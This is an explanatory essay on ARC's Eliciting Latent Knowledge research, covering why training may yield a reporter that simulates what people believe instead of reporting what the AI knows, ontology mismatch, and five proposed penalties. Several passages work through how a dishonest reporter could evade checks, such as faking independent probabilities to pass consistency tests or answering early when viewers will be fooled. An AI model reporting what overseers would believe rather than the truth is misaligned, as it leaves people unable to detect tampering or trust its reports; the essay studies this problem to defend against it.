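If we add one more training scene, in which a thief takes the diamond but a reflection on the glass convinces the labeller that it is still there, the direct translator answers "stolen" and is marked wrong. The human simulator repeats the labeller's mistake and is marked right. If each reporter always gives 99% probability to its chosen answer, and the loss on a scene is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the label, then the loss is about 0.01 when the answer matches the label and 4.6 when it doesn't. Over the 1,001 scenes, the direct translator's average loss is 0.0146 and the simulator's is 0.0101, so one bad label has made the direct translator's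 loss about 46% higher.

### Mistakes in the labels

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Look where I’m pointing, not at my finger*, had treated such mistakes as central to the problem. In his example, one person puts objects in front of an AI's webcam and another presses a button when she sees a strawberry. One day she slips on a banana peel and accidentally presses the button when the object is a scarf. Neither strawberries nor her beliefs explain this, so the best model of the button has to include banana peels. He argued that a sufficiently advanced AI will always predict the labels best by modelling the labeller and anything else that might press the button. He didn't think the problem was impossible to solve, since an algorithm might, for instance, keep all its inferences about the labeller in one part of its model, separate from its concept of a strawberry.

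A slip like this doesn't help the human simulator, which reproduces beliefs and not accidents, but the reflection does, because the same kind of scene would fool people again. Christiano and colleagues therefore worried about systematic errors, and accepted that enough of them would make training favor the simulator however well the builder designed everything else.

ARC set aside the problem of label errors mainly because perfect labels would still leave the two reporters tied. A training method that favoured the direct translator in a tie would also tolerate some errors. In the invented example, a regularizer that added more than about 0.0046 to the simulator's average loss would outweigh the one bad label, and ten such labels would require about ten times as much. ARC thought it made little sense to ask how clean the labels had to be before anyone knew the size of this margin.

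Christiano and colleagues also saw several ways to reduce errors or limit the damage:

- Penalise an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is better.
- Train an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong, so that people can withhold judgement in doubtful cases.
- Find the few training examples with an unusually large influence on the reporter, then recheck them or throw them out.
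- Make training more efficient. If it took only 10,000 examples to learn the direct translator, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be tolerable.

They had reservations about the last of these, because the hardest cases might need a lot of data and some ways of learning from less data could favour the simulator. ARC's order of work makes sense, but its main argument relies on a margin for error that won't exist until somebody finds a method that breaks the tie against the simulator.

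### Does the reporter need its own model of people?

A predictor that forecasts videos with people in them probably already models how people think. If developers train the predictor and reporter together, it seems almost inevitable that the reporter will reuse that model of people. Christiano had given this as a reason to expect the baseline plan to fail, because the AI would already have the machinery for predicting people but might not have any for turning its own knowledge into language.

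The ELK report nevertheless assumes that the reporter builds its own model of people. Christiano and colleagues argued that hiding the predictor's knowledge of people from the reporter wouldn't solve the problem, because the reporter could still build its own model, and this might be simpler than honest translation. A reporter that does this behaves like one that uses the predictor's knowledge in most other respects, so they considered it the harder case. It is also a more general counterexample, because it applies even if the predictor's domain contains no people.

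Modelling a person could be simpler than telling the truth because the human simulator needs only the human's model of the world, while the direct translator needs the map $c$, which could be very large. In the Game of Life, a few rules might describe how an object moves and decays even if it consists of a million cells, but the direct translator has to store the whole pattern. Christiano wrote in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* that this argument felt "kind of shaky", that $c$ might turn out to be simple, and that someone should work through specific examples.

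The failure is possible wherever the simulator's model comes from, but the source could affect how likely it is. Suppose the predictor stores both the diamond's presence and the viewer's belief in it as readable directions. Each reporter would then need to learn only a single set of weights, so the dishonest reporter would be just as easy to learn as the honest one.

### Which reporter would training find?

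Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce the loss. Christiano and colleagues said it was not obvious which of the two reporters this would produce. According to Astral Codex Ten, an AI trained with perfect labels would choose between them for inscrutable reasons of its own or "just flip a coin".

Countless functions fit any finite set of scenes, and a network does well on new ones only because its design and training favour some of those functions over others. ARC acknowledged that the plan could not be expected to generalise without a regularizer or some assumption about what gradient descent tends to learn. The coin comparison is misleading because these tendencies might reliably favour the direct translator or reliably favour the simulator. The identical loss shows that the training data do not determine which one is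 learned. It gives no reason to think that gradient descent would usually produce the simulator, and ARC did not say that it would.

Under ARC's rules the breaker had still won, because the builder had no argument that training would avoid the simulator. But Christiano also thought people could learn a lot by testing real models. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, he urged researchers to test whether systems trained to be honest on questions people can check stay honest on questions they can't, and several groups later ran such experiments. In the theoretical argument, the builder could try to break the tie between the two reporters either by adding training scenes on which they disagree or by penalising the simulator even where they agree.

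## When the model's concepts do not match ours (December 2021)

Christiano and colleagues first tried to improve the training data. The human simulator and the direct translator fit the original data equally well because every label records what a viewer believed. If the builder could find scenes that fool viewers and label them with what really happened, the simulator would get those scenes wrong and training would favour the direct translator. They considered three sources of such labels, and the breaker had a counterexample to each. The last counterexample was an ontology mismatch, in which the model's internal variables do not correspond to human concepts.

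### An operator who labels their own tricks

The person who plans a trick knows more about it than the people watching. The builder therefore has a trusted person operate the vault by hand and try to fool the viewers, then uses the operator's account as the label. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and builds a plan around one of them. A viewer checks three others, finds nothing wrong, and decides that the camera is working. A reporter that simulates this viewer gives the wrong answer, while the direct translator gives the right one as long as the predictor has detected the trick.

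The breaker replies that the viewer would have understood the trick if the operator had explained it. The operator knew where to look but had no concepts that the viewer lacked. A bad reporter could therefore simulate a viewer who patiently checks all hundred weaknesses. Some checks would take too long. For example, if the operator encrypts a message, a viewer might need exponential time to recover it. This reporter therefore does the best inference it can with human concepts.

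Christiano and colleagues argued that this restores the tie. If the predictor expects a normal-looking video because it has found weakness 9, a reporter that searches about as well will find it too. If the predictor has missed it, the direct translator is also wrong.

The reporters would give different answers only after training, when the vault's AI uses knowledge that no human has. It might exploit a property of transistors that corrupts the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. A reporter that predicts how a human operator would label this scene has to model someone who found the plan by luck and would be as surprised by the outcome as any viewer. Christiano and colleagues conceded that luck isn't the most likely explanation. But nothing so improbable would have appeared in the reporter's training, and they thought the best explanation might be even worse, for example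 that someone has assassinated the operator and a more intelligent AI is now making the decisions.

### Assistants that extend human understanding

If people lack the concepts they need, AI assistants could help them acquire some. Christiano and colleagues used "doing science" to mean all the ways people improve their understanding of the world, from reading books to running experiments, and proposed automating as much of it as possible. An operator with this new knowledge could set tricks that nobody with only the old concepts could follow, so a simulator limited to those concepts would get them wrong.

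The assistants might themselves be untrustworthy. Several proposals try to avoid this by training AI systems only on tasks that break down into pieces small enough for people to check. They include debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, and iterated amplification, in which a person answers hard questions by handing parts of them to AI assistants. None of these methods was finished, but ARC let the builder assume that they all work, because Christiano had spent some time thinking about how they might fail and thought the most severe difficulties would remain even if they worked.

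The breaker replies that the assistants may need more resources than gradient descent did to reach the predictor's knowledge, because gradient descent found it by adjusting parameters, while the assistants have to use steps that people can follow. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes proteins fold into. Christiano and colleagues thought it very plausible that a model able to explain *why* a protein folds as it does would take far more resources to train than a future version of AlphaFold that only predicts the result. ARC's rules let the builder use only slightly more resources than the predictor requires. The assistants might therefore leave part of the predictor's knowledge unexplained, and a reporter that simulates the best-informed humans possible within that limit would miss any attack that relies on that part.

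This counterexample depends on ARC's rule about resources, and on a guess that gradient descent can learn some things that people doing science can't learn with similar resources. A builder could win the round by disproving this guess. Christiano and colleagues claimed only that it was plausible, but they didn't see how anyone would disprove it. A breaker could answer "no" whenever someone suggested a way for people to learn some fact, and it would be difficult to catch the breaker in a contradiction.

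In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano had considered a related idea, having the assistants build better instruments. A human simulator has to model whatever the labellers observe, so with enough ingenious sensors, simulating the labellers could become more complicated than translating honestly. He doubted this would give more than a modest advantage. Even a very capable assistant might only be able to build smaller and smaller cameras, and the simulator might work out roughly who would win a contest between sensors and attackers without modelling every device. He also found it odd that people would need new physical sensors to extract something the model already knew.

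### Letting people borrow the best model

The third strategy is imitative generalization, which Christiano had argued against with his example of a world model made of atoms. It favours descriptions of the world that predict well and that people find believable. Suppose every husky in a set of labelled dog photos is standing on snow. A network could learn that a photo with a white lower half shows a husky. A person would find this rule absurd and prefer one about large, fluffy dogs that look like wolves. Both rules fit the photos, so the method uses human judgement to choose between them.

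For the vault, the description would be a change to people's Bayes net. The builder trains a model to predict how a person would forecast the video after adopting a given change, then uses that model to search for the best change. A person then uses the changed net to operate the vault and label the scenes.

This answers the objection about computation, because the search no longer has to proceed by steps people understand. In the best case, it would find a net as good as the predictor's with about the same amount of computation. The builder hopes the change will add something useful, such as an account of how transistors behave, and leave the concepts "diamond" and "robber" unchanged.

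The breaker replies that the best net may have no variable for "diamond". It might also have a variable with that name that stands for something else, which could be worse if nobody noticed. People who adopted the net would forecast the video extremely well, but it isn't clear how they could label anything except the video.

ARC's refusal to assume readable representations matters more here than in the earlier rounds. The operator's labels fail because humans don't know some things, and the assistants fail because explanations may take too many resources. Setting aside the technical problems ARC had agreed to overlook, imitative generalization fails only if the best model lacks a variable that people can recognise as the diamond. A builder allowed to assume that such a variable exists would have survived this round.

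Christiano and colleagues did not think the counterexample made the problem hopeless. They compared the situation to aliens handing us the code that simulates our universe, enough computing power to run it, and the program that turns the simulation into video. Discovering the rules in that code might have taken humanity tens of thousands of years. But people could watch the simulation run, and it might take them only a few years to find the right match between its parts and ordinary objects and for everything to "click into place".

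"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" aims to describe a procedure by which people could tell that a match between the net's concepts and ours is correct, for any net a breaker might propose. Nobody would need to run the procedure in practice, but a builder who could define it might be able to turn it into a training loss for the reporter.

An earlier working note that came out of a week's collaboration with Christiano, *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, shows how an appealing test can fail. Let $P'$ be the AI's rule for moving the world forward, $P$ the human's rule, and $c$ the map from the AI's states to the human's. If the map is right, it seems that translating a state $s'$ and then applying the human's rule should give the same result as applying the AI's rule and then translating:

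$$P(c(s')) = c(P'(s')).$$

But a map that turns every state into an empty world passes this test, because an empty world stays empty. De Blanc's requirement that matching states produce similar sensor readings would rule out this map, but not a map that translates a tampered vault into a safe one.

### Could better labels ever be enough?

ARC's three rounds do not prove that every way of improving the labels must fail. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a more general result. They describe the world as a graph of causes and effects, in which an AI answers questions and an evaluator rewards each answer that matches the evaluator's own best guess. They call an AI robustly capable if it earns the highest reward it can however the conditions in that world shift. They then consider two cases:

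- The evaluator makes mistakes in training, and the AI can learn the pattern in them. Every robustly capable AI will then reproduce the evaluator's judgements instead of answering honestly.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. A training method that is indifferent between robustly capable AIs may then produce either an honest one or one that simulates the evaluator.

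In one of their examples, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty and gets every label right. An AI trained on those labels could learn to predict whether code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. The two predictions differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The case with perfect labels closely matches ARC's rounds. Each strategy produces a better-informed evaluator, but the evaluator would still be wrong in some situation. The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows that a simulator is possible but doesn't establish how probable it is, and it applies only to methods that don't distinguish between AIs that perform equally well. It might not apply to a method that used the network's internals to select among those AIs.

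Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI's model contains the same variables as the real world, explicitly setting aside ontology mismatch. The direct translator and the simulator can therefore do equally well in training even if the AI's concepts all match ours. A mismatch makes the builder's position worse by blocking imitative generalization as a source of correct labels. It could also make the direct translator much harder to learn than the simulator, so training would tend to produce the simulator.

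### What a mismatch might look like

The standard example of a mismatch is a change in physics. People think in terms of solid objects, fluids and "complicated stuff we don't quite understand", while the AI thinks in terms of atoms and empty space. Or people might use today's particle physics while the AI thinks of reality as vibrating strings. Christiano and colleagues found such cases useful for building simple examples but did not think they were very likely. They also thought such a mismatch would be unusually easy to deal with. People could track how the new structures make up the old ones, so science might do better than gradient descent here, and a suitable regularizer would probably pick out the right translation.

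A model could also reason at a higher level of abstraction than people do. An AI might forecast the distant future from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread through societies, without referring to what any individual believes or wants. These principles would still have implications for individuals, and the AI should be able to predict what a particular person will say. But if its reasoning differs enough from ours, training could still produce a reporter that predicts people's words without using the real correspondence between the AI's concepts and ours.

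The Alignment Research Center was by far the most worried about a messier mismatch, in which the model's structure is neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours and might not consist of anything people would call abstractions. The model might mix rules about how to think with beliefs about the world, or reason from a tangle of correlations that captures real regularities but has no hierarchy. Its researchers found this hard to describe and thought it was easier to point to the language models of the time, which contained some computations that researchers could recognise and many that they couldn't.

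That evidence is weaker than it may sound, because a computation that nobody has interpreted could be alien, or it could be a familiar concept stored in an unexpected way, as OthelloGPT's board turned out to be. Christiano and colleagues did not think that anyone knew enough to be confident. They said it was certainly possible that language models mostly use human concepts and that researchers just need to find them. It also seemed possible to them that the models do some of their thinking in ways that have no short explanation, and that they will become harder to understand as they overtake people. They called the optimistic stories plausible but said these may be "lacking in imagination". Other researchers have argued that any accurate model will tend to converge on the same concepts, but ARC's position didn't require this to be false.

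They were just as unsure how much of ELK depends on mismatches. They tentatively divided the problem into ontology identification, which deals with mismatches, and what they called learned optimization, in which the predictor itself runs a process that learns or plans. It might do this by building a quick new model of part of the world for each input, perhaps leaving some of the knowledge in a model that didn't exist when training ended. Their rough plan was to find the inner learner and apply ELK to it in turn, but they couldn't judge the plan until they understood ontology identification better. They were therefore very uncertain whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. These percentages are not estimates of how likely a mismatch is.

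Christiano had already concluded that concepts unlike ours might not be dangerous in themselves. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, he noted that even a correct translation into human concepts loses information. If an AI models bacteria and a person has only the concept "sick", the translation omits which bacteria live where, and the course of the illness looks random. He worried at first that this loss would hide threats such as tiny machines that no human concept describes.

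On reflection, Christiano tentatively thought it was probably fine, because events that people can't understand matter only if they have consequences that people do understand. Suppose the machines nudge apparently random events in people's brains so that those people end up choosing to make more paperclips. An AI that knows about the bias could report it without explaining the machines. This view assumes that people can get truthful answers about the consequences. Christiano still worried about corrupted observations, where the person's concepts are good enough to describe what happened but the reporter relies on a camera that someone has hacked. For ARC, then, a mismatch is a problem mainly because it may make the correct dictionary for *familiar* concepts hard to find.

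### Does the dictionary exist?

All of this assumes there is a correct dictionary. Christiano and colleagues admitted they could support that assumption only with an intuition. They thought a better philosophical understanding of how two models of the same reality match up was one possible route to solving ELK, though perhaps not a necessary one. Five years later, Friedl and colleagues raised the same difficulty more bluntly, asking what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's own model.

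ARC's method lets researchers postpone this question, just as it let them do without a definition of knowledge, because the breaker needs only clear cases. If someone solved all of those, ARC could go on to cases where the right behaviour is unclear. This order is reasonable, but it helps the breaker more than the builder, because a builder who wants to define a loss for the reporter may need to know what makes a dictionary correct.

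### Counting the cost in the Game of Life

ARC used the Game of Life as a case in which the dictionary definitely exists. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The humans see only block totals, which they explain with a rulebook of five specific objects, called A to E, and two vague categories for everything else, "active" and "stable". For example, colliding objects become active, and an active region turns into an A (a motionless object of size 4) on 5% of steps and emits a D (the object that moves diagonally) on 2%.

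*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* describes what tampering could look like in such a world. The humans there rely on walls of "still life", patterns that don't change, to keep out "soup", which changes constantly. An adversary with the local equivalent of nanotechnology turns part of a wall into soup that controls its own cell count, so the humans see the same totals as before. A human simulator therefore reports a solid wall, while the direct translator reports soup because it checks the cells.

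The same note shows how an honest answer could look worse than a false one. The humans in its example know that soup sometimes produces gliders (small patterns that travel across the grid), but they have never heard of a glider gun, which produces them continually. If the AI truthfully forecast that a billion gliders were about to emerge from some soup, the humans would use their rulebook to assign this a probability of almost zero. A builder who rewarded answers for sounding believable would train the AI not to mention the gliders.

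Christiano and colleagues used their own version to compare how much information each reporter needs. They assumed that looking for a given pattern on the grid, or adding up the cells in a block, takes very little information. Under that assumption, the direct translator's dictionary, which lists the cell pattern for each object, grows in proportion to the number of cells in the patterns, while the human simulator's rulebook grows more slowly as the objects get bigger.

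As an invented example, suppose there are five patterns of $n$ cells each, and recording whether a cell is alive takes one bit. The dictionary then takes $5n$ bits. If the human rulebook always takes 2,000 bits, the two are the same length when $5n = 2{,}000$, or $n = 400$. The dictionary is shorter for smaller patterns and longer for larger ones.

| Invented example: cells per pattern | Dictionary (direct translator) | Rulebook (human simulator) |
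|---|---|---|
| 13 | 65 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 400 | 2,000 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 10,000 | 50,000 bits | 2,000 bits |

A rulebook that grows slowly only delays the crossover. If the rulebook takes $2{,}000 + 50\sqrt{n}$ bits, for instance, the two are equal at about 656 cells instead of 400.

By this count, the direct translator is much simpler for the objects in ARC's example, the largest of which has size 13. The simulator is simpler only if the objects are far bigger. ARC made a similar argument about running time, because checking for a pattern means looking at every cell in it. That argument relies on the further assumption that people who live among bigger objects also make coarser observations, so their own inferences still take little computation.

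Christiano had given another reason to expect the rulebook to be short. People may form their picture of the world by looking for simple models that predict well. If so, the rulebook is already about as short as it can be. No similar process has shortened the dictionary.

The weakest part of the comparison is its count of one bit per cell, which assumes that a pattern has no regularity that would allow a shorter description. A one-carat diamond contains about $10^{22}$ carbon atoms, but a reporter reading a model that represents the world as atoms could use Yudkowsky's one-line definition for a diamond of any size. The length of the dictionary therefore depends much more on how irregular a human concept looks in the model's terms than on how many parts the model uses to represent it.

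This is consistent with ARC's view that a purely physical mismatch would be relatively easy to translate. It also means that ARC's most precise example, the Game of Life, illustrates the kind of mismatch that ARC thought unlikely. For the disorderly kind, where the dictionary might be enormous, ARC had no example that anyone could write down and measure.

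## Penalties meant to favour the honest reporter (December 2021)

After better labels failed to separate the two reporters, Christiano and colleagues turned to how a reporter arrives at its answers. They thought a builder would have to use information beyond the reporter's behaviour, because many reporters score well in training and then mislead people on new scenes. The later theorem by Friedl and colleagues is consistent with this view, since it rules out a guarantee of honesty only for training methods that depend on behaviour alone.

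The builder's new tool was a regularizer. Training now minimises

$$\text{loss}(r) + \lambda\, R(r),$$

where $r$ is the reporter, $R$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ sets its strength. If the labels are perfect, the direct translator and the human simulator have the same loss, and whichever has the lower penalty wins. The builder needs some feature of the reporter's parameters or computation that costs the simulator more than it costs the translator. ARC tried five. The breaker had an answer to each of them, though ARC found some of those answers much less convincing than others.

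### Complexity

A builder might penalise complexity, expecting the translator to be simpler than the simulator. The simulator needs a person's whole model of the world, while the translator's dictionary can leave out how human concepts affect one another. ARC's sample code measures complexity by adding up the squares of the reporter's parameters. Christiano and colleagues didn't think the exact measure mattered, because they expected the same counterexample to defeat essentially any measure.

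The builder can widen the gap by training a separate reporter for each kind of question. A reporter that only reports where the diamonds are needs very few definitions if it translates, but it still needs the human's model if it simulates. Even one trustworthy reporter of this kind might be useful, since the builder could then train a general reporter to agree with it.

The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. The human's model doesn't change, so the simulator stays the same size, but the translator may have to grow. If the question is how many people are in the room, the translator might be fairly short for a predictor that represents the world as rigid bodies. If the predictor uses molecules, atoms or fields instead, each further layer could add more steps between its variables and a person. Physics has a limited number of layers, but Christiano and colleagues thought other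 kinds of mismatch could also lengthen the translator, and that translation might already be complicated for the networks of 2021.

This penalty works only if the dictionary is shorter than the human's model of the world. In the Game of Life, the result of this comparison differed between small and large patterns.

### Computation time

Simulating a person also takes time. To answer even one question, the simulator has to work out what a person would infer from the video, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred. The builder can therefore penalise the average time a reporter takes to answer.

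A large predictor is a problem here too, because the translator might have to process a great many of its $10^{13}$ variables, and even a fast operation adds up. But the simulator also takes longer on harder scenes, since it does the best inference it can. The translator can use the results of inference the predictor has already done, and this advantage could grow as AI systems get larger.

In an invented example, translating always takes 10 million steps, while simulating takes 1 million steps on an easy scene and 1 billion on a hard one. The simulator is faster on average if fewer than about 0.9% of the training scenes are hard, and slower if more are, so a builder could try to win by adding hard scenes.

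The breaker replies that the scenes may be hard in the wrong way. If a scene depends on an encrypted message, the predictor can't decrypt it either, so a simulator that doesn't decrypt it does no worse than the translator. The builder needs scenes where the answer takes a lot of computation to infer with the human's model but the predictor has found it anyway, and where no shortcut would save the simulator more time than translating would. Christiano and colleagues didn't know how to build such a dataset, but they couldn't rule one out, and they wrote that this counterexample "offers much more hope" than the earlier ones.

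*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* presents an argument that a penalty on slow computation should always favour reusing the predictor's own variables, because mapping them onto a human's model takes extra work. It also gives the rebuttal that the result depends on what counts as time (for example, the number of steps that must happen one after another) and on how the penalty trades speed against description length, so the penalty could still favour the simulator unless it is tuned very carefully.

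### Dependence on late variables

The predicted video is the last thing the predictor computes. A reporter that needs the video to say where the diamond is looks suspicious, because the predictor must have already modelled the diamond itself to predict the video. The builder can let the reporter choose which activations to read, then penalise it for all the computation that produced them.

The builder also has to penalise the reporter's computation. Otherwise the reporter could read only the earliest inputs and rederive everything else. In ARC's version, the reporter gets the question, the start of the video, the plan, and the random numbers that the predictor uses to pick one possible course of events. It must recompute anything else it needs, so a single penalty on time replaces both penalties.

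In an example with invented times, a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera in minute 1 and takes the diamond in minute 5. In minute 10 the screen rips and viewers realise what happened. The translator can answer "stolen" once the predictor has computed minute 5, but the simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed minute 10, because its answer depends on whether viewers find out.

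The breaker changes the robber to one so competent that viewers will never see a clue, and who will go through with the theft only if it is undetectable. In minute 1 it is already clear that no viewer will think the diamond has been stolen, though not yet whether it will be. A bad reporter could stop as soon as it finds an argument that *either* the diamond will be safe *or* people will believe it is. It would then answer "safe" in minute 1, well before the translator can answer.

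Training could teach a reporter this trick if the trick ever saves time on a correctly labelled scene, perhaps one where a robber rigs the camera and then abandons the theft. The penalty is reliable only if the predictor always computes what happens before it can compute what people will believe. That seems reasonable to expect in most scenes, but it may fail when a robber plans around the camera, which is the kind of case the vault's owners were worried about. Entrants to the 2022 prize extended this penalty and the next one, and the Alignment Research Center found counterexamples to those versions too.

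### Compatibility with many predictors

A translator is specific to one predictor. It might check whether there is a diamond in the room by testing whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would give gibberish for a predictor where those variables stand for anything else. The simulator reads only the variables that hold the video, so it would work with any predictor that stores video in the same way. The builder can therefore add a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works well with, alongside the penalty for complexity or time. A reporter works well with a predictor, roughly, if people find its answers plausible given the predicted video.

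Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that this might sound like an arbitrary hack, but argued that anyone who knows the human's model and how the predictor's variables correspond to it already knows a lot about the predictor. The translator's parameters could therefore be used both to answer questions and to help describe the predictor, so that the translator and predictor together take fewer parameters than they would separately.

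The table gives invented numbers for two predictors, one with a long description and one with a short description.

| Invented example, in bits | Complicated predictor | Simple predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor alone | 1,000,000 | 500 |
| Human simulator | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Direct translator | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Saved by using the translator to describe the predictor | 9,000 | at most 500 |
| Total with the simulator | 1,002,000 | 2,500 |
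| Total with the translator | 1,001,000 | at least 10,000 |

The translator wins in the first column even though it is five times as long as the simulator. It can't win in the second column because a 500-bit description can be shortened by at most 500 bits.

The breaker therefore chooses a predictor that is short to describe but has an enormous number of variables, such as a model of physics in which every atom obeys the same few laws. The simulator can then store a description of the predictor, check a random part of the predictor against it before answering each question, and give nonsense answers if the check fails. This simulator works with exactly one predictor, so it gets the best possible score on the new penalty, and storing the description adds very little complexity.

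This counterexample has a weakness. A predictor has to represent how things are likely to start out as well as the laws they follow. It has to assign a higher probability to a room containing people than to one containing a random cloud of atoms, and that prior includes all its information about human psychology. A useful predictor might therefore always need a long description. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this would save the penalty, since the simulator could help to describe the people in the predictor just as well as the translator could, but they said the question was not completely settled.

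The penalty also needs a practical way to count predictors. ARC proposed searching for the simplest alternative predictor that the reporter would fit, and treating the reporter as more specific if that alternative is nearly as complicated as the real predictor. Without further checks, the search would return a predictor that always predicts, with certainty, that nothing interesting will happen, much as a map to an empty world passed the test in the Game of Life note.

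The builder needs to assume that the predictor takes much more information to describe than the translator does. ARC thought this seemed to be the typical case, and that the penalty had significant promise there. Because ARC judged proposals by their worst case, a simple predictor was enough for it to reject the penalty.

### Inconsistency across inputs

These four penalties depend on a reporter's size, its speed or what it reads. The fifth depends on patterns in its answers across many inputs. Suppose two scenes involve almost the same actions, but the tampering is obvious in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering in that scene and denies it in the other may be basing its answers on what people can see.

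Christiano had considered a version of this idea in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. A scene with a perfectly hacked camera is close to scenes with slightly botched hacks, so a truthful account should change smoothly between them, while the simulator's account changes abruptly. He couldn't find a way to define "close" inside the AI's model without relying on brittle assumptions about how that model stores information.

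The ELK report works through a different check, based on correlations. A robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops them. Across some set of plans, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened, so the diamond looks safe about 2% of the time.

Some of the plans have an innocuous-looking property, $X$, such as repeatedly reading the same location in memory, which can corrupt nearby memory and eventually the camera. The predictor models this mechanism and assigns tampering a 49% probability when $X$ holds. People can notice $X$ but don't see why it matters, so they still assign tampering a 1% probability. For plans with $X$, the predictor assigns about a 50% probability to the diamond looking safe, while people assign 2%.

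The simulator takes its videos from the predictor and its explanations from people. Half of the videos show a safe diamond, and a person watching one of these would consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely, because both started at 1%. The simulator therefore gives each explanation about a 25% chance overall. But it almost never reports both, since either one explains the video on its own.

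| For plans with property $X$ | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Diamond really safe | 1% | 25% |
| Both | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Both, if the two were independent | 0.5% | 6% |

The simulator's 0.5% is ARC's figure, and seems to be the chance of both tampering and safety given that the diamond looks safe. Over all plans with $X$, the chance should be about half that, which makes the anticorrelation slightly stronger. With either figure, the simulator's answers, unlike the translator's, make tampering and safety strongly anticorrelated, as if tampering with a camera made the vault worse at stopping robbers.

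The two events might not actually be independent, for instance because the vault has the resources to do only one of them. The simulator would still imply a stronger negative correlation than the translator whenever people underestimate how often the diamond will look safe. When they overestimate it, the correlation that reveals the simulator is positive. The check therefore has to compare people's expectations with the predictor's forecasts to determine which direction of correlation to penalise.

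### How a bad reporter could pass

A simulator treats each input separately, so it would have to change to pass this check. The breaker's improved version starts from the simulator's answers and looks for pairs of events whose correlation would expose the simulator. It then adjusts the probabilities to remove the correlation, without changing how often the diamond looks safe.

In the example above, the reporter could give a 29.3% chance of tampering, a 29.3% chance that the diamond is safe, and an 8.6% chance of both. These events are independent, because 0.293 squared is about 0.086. They also explain why the diamond looks safe 50% of the time, since 29.3 + 29.3 − 8.6 = 50. The reporter passes, but it overstates the chance that the diamond is safe by a factor of 29.

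Passing might take a lot of computation. Most of the extra work involves only the human's model, so it is negligible if the predictor is big enough. But the reporter also has to find out which way people are wrong about $X$, and the obvious method is to run the whole predictor on several inputs. The breaker gets around this by supposing that there is an intermediate model that takes little computation to run. If the human's model has $N$ variables, the intermediate one $2N$ and the predictor $10^{12}N$, the reporter could consult the intermediate model a thousand times and still use a tiny fraction of the computation needed to run the predictor once.

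This is an extra assumption. The intermediate model could be much larger than the human's, but it must take far less computation to run than the predictor and still be good enough to identify the errors that the checks would expose. If no such model exists, answering honestly might be the way to stay consistent that takes the least computation. ARC compared this to a result about interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions powerful provers. A single prover can work out the most convincing thing to say, but two provers who can't communicate must give consistent answers without either knowing what the verifier asked the other, and they generally can't do this even with exponential time.

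Christiano and colleagues suspected that some way to cheat would always exist, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. They called their argument that cheating could also be fast "very far from watertight", and thought it quite possible that some check would give the translator a large advantage. The builder also faced a problem, because people's own models contain systematic errors. An honest reporter therefore won't look perfectly consistent to people, and a cheat that overcorrects could look better than the truth. They had very little idea whether this problem would defeat the approach.

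### How close ARC thought it was

Christiano and colleagues at first thought the core of the problem was finding any loss that prefers the translator. By the time they published, they thought several of their techniques could handle the simplest version of the counterexample. They were no longer sure whether they faced a fundamental difficulty or a series of technical problems with particular methods. If there was a fundamental difficulty, they didn't think anyone had yet produced a counterexample that captured it cleanly.

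ARC was most hopeful about combining the penalties on time and late variables with consistency checks. Even where this combination fails, it may force a bad reporter to learn honest translation as one of its tools. For example, the reporter that stops early when viewers are bound to be fooled still has to translate in many other scenes. If people could identify its other tricks, they could remove them and keep the translator. ARC hoped to do this with imitative generalization, in which people would play the training game themselves and learn whatever information helps them win. ARC thought it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that better penalties would make a typical bad reporter work in this way.

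Another idea was to examine *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. For example, people expect a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes to be there after 11. The translator's answers fit this expectation because they reveal a relationship inside the predictor, while the simulator's fit because the simulator searches for stories that people would accept. ARC was probably more excited about this approach than any other, but it couldn't yet define a "reason" or say exactly how a training method would use one.

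The Alignment Research Center (ARC) advised developers to train many reporters with different combinations of penalties and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that fails will probably say what a human would have said, so even a single alarming answer deserves attention. This stops working if training rewards reporters for being alarming or for merely disagreeing with one another. In the comments on its announcement, ARC said that its method was poorly suited to judging how much each penalty would help outside the worst case, and that finding out would take messier experimental work.

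The authors differed about the odds of finding a worst-case solution. Christiano's 50% estimate covers any solution, including ones nobody had thought of, so it is not an estimate that one of these five penalties would work.

Readable representations would have made some of the penalties more likely to work. When a commenter asked about interpretability research, the Alignment Research Center replied that if the right interpretation of a network is simple, penalties like these should easily pick out the direct translator. This is clearest for the complexity and time penalties, where the breaker's counterexamples depend on translation being complex or slow. But if the viewer's belief is just as easy to read as the diamond's location, neither penalty does much to favour the honest answer. Simple translation also wouldn't help with the competent robber, because the predictor could still compute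 what people will believe before it computes what happens to the diamond.

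## Assumptions about activations that the program turned down (2021–2022)

Christiano and colleagues discussed readable representations most directly in an appendix on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network computes its outputs and which intermediate results it uses. People who understood a predictor well enough could read the diamond's location from its activations, and wouldn't need to train a reporter to tell them. Christiano and colleagues asked how complicated the interpretations would have to become, and how researchers (or the tools they build) would decide which one was correct.

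### The argument in the appendix

The appendix is only a few paragraphs long. Written out as premises, its argument goes roughly like this:

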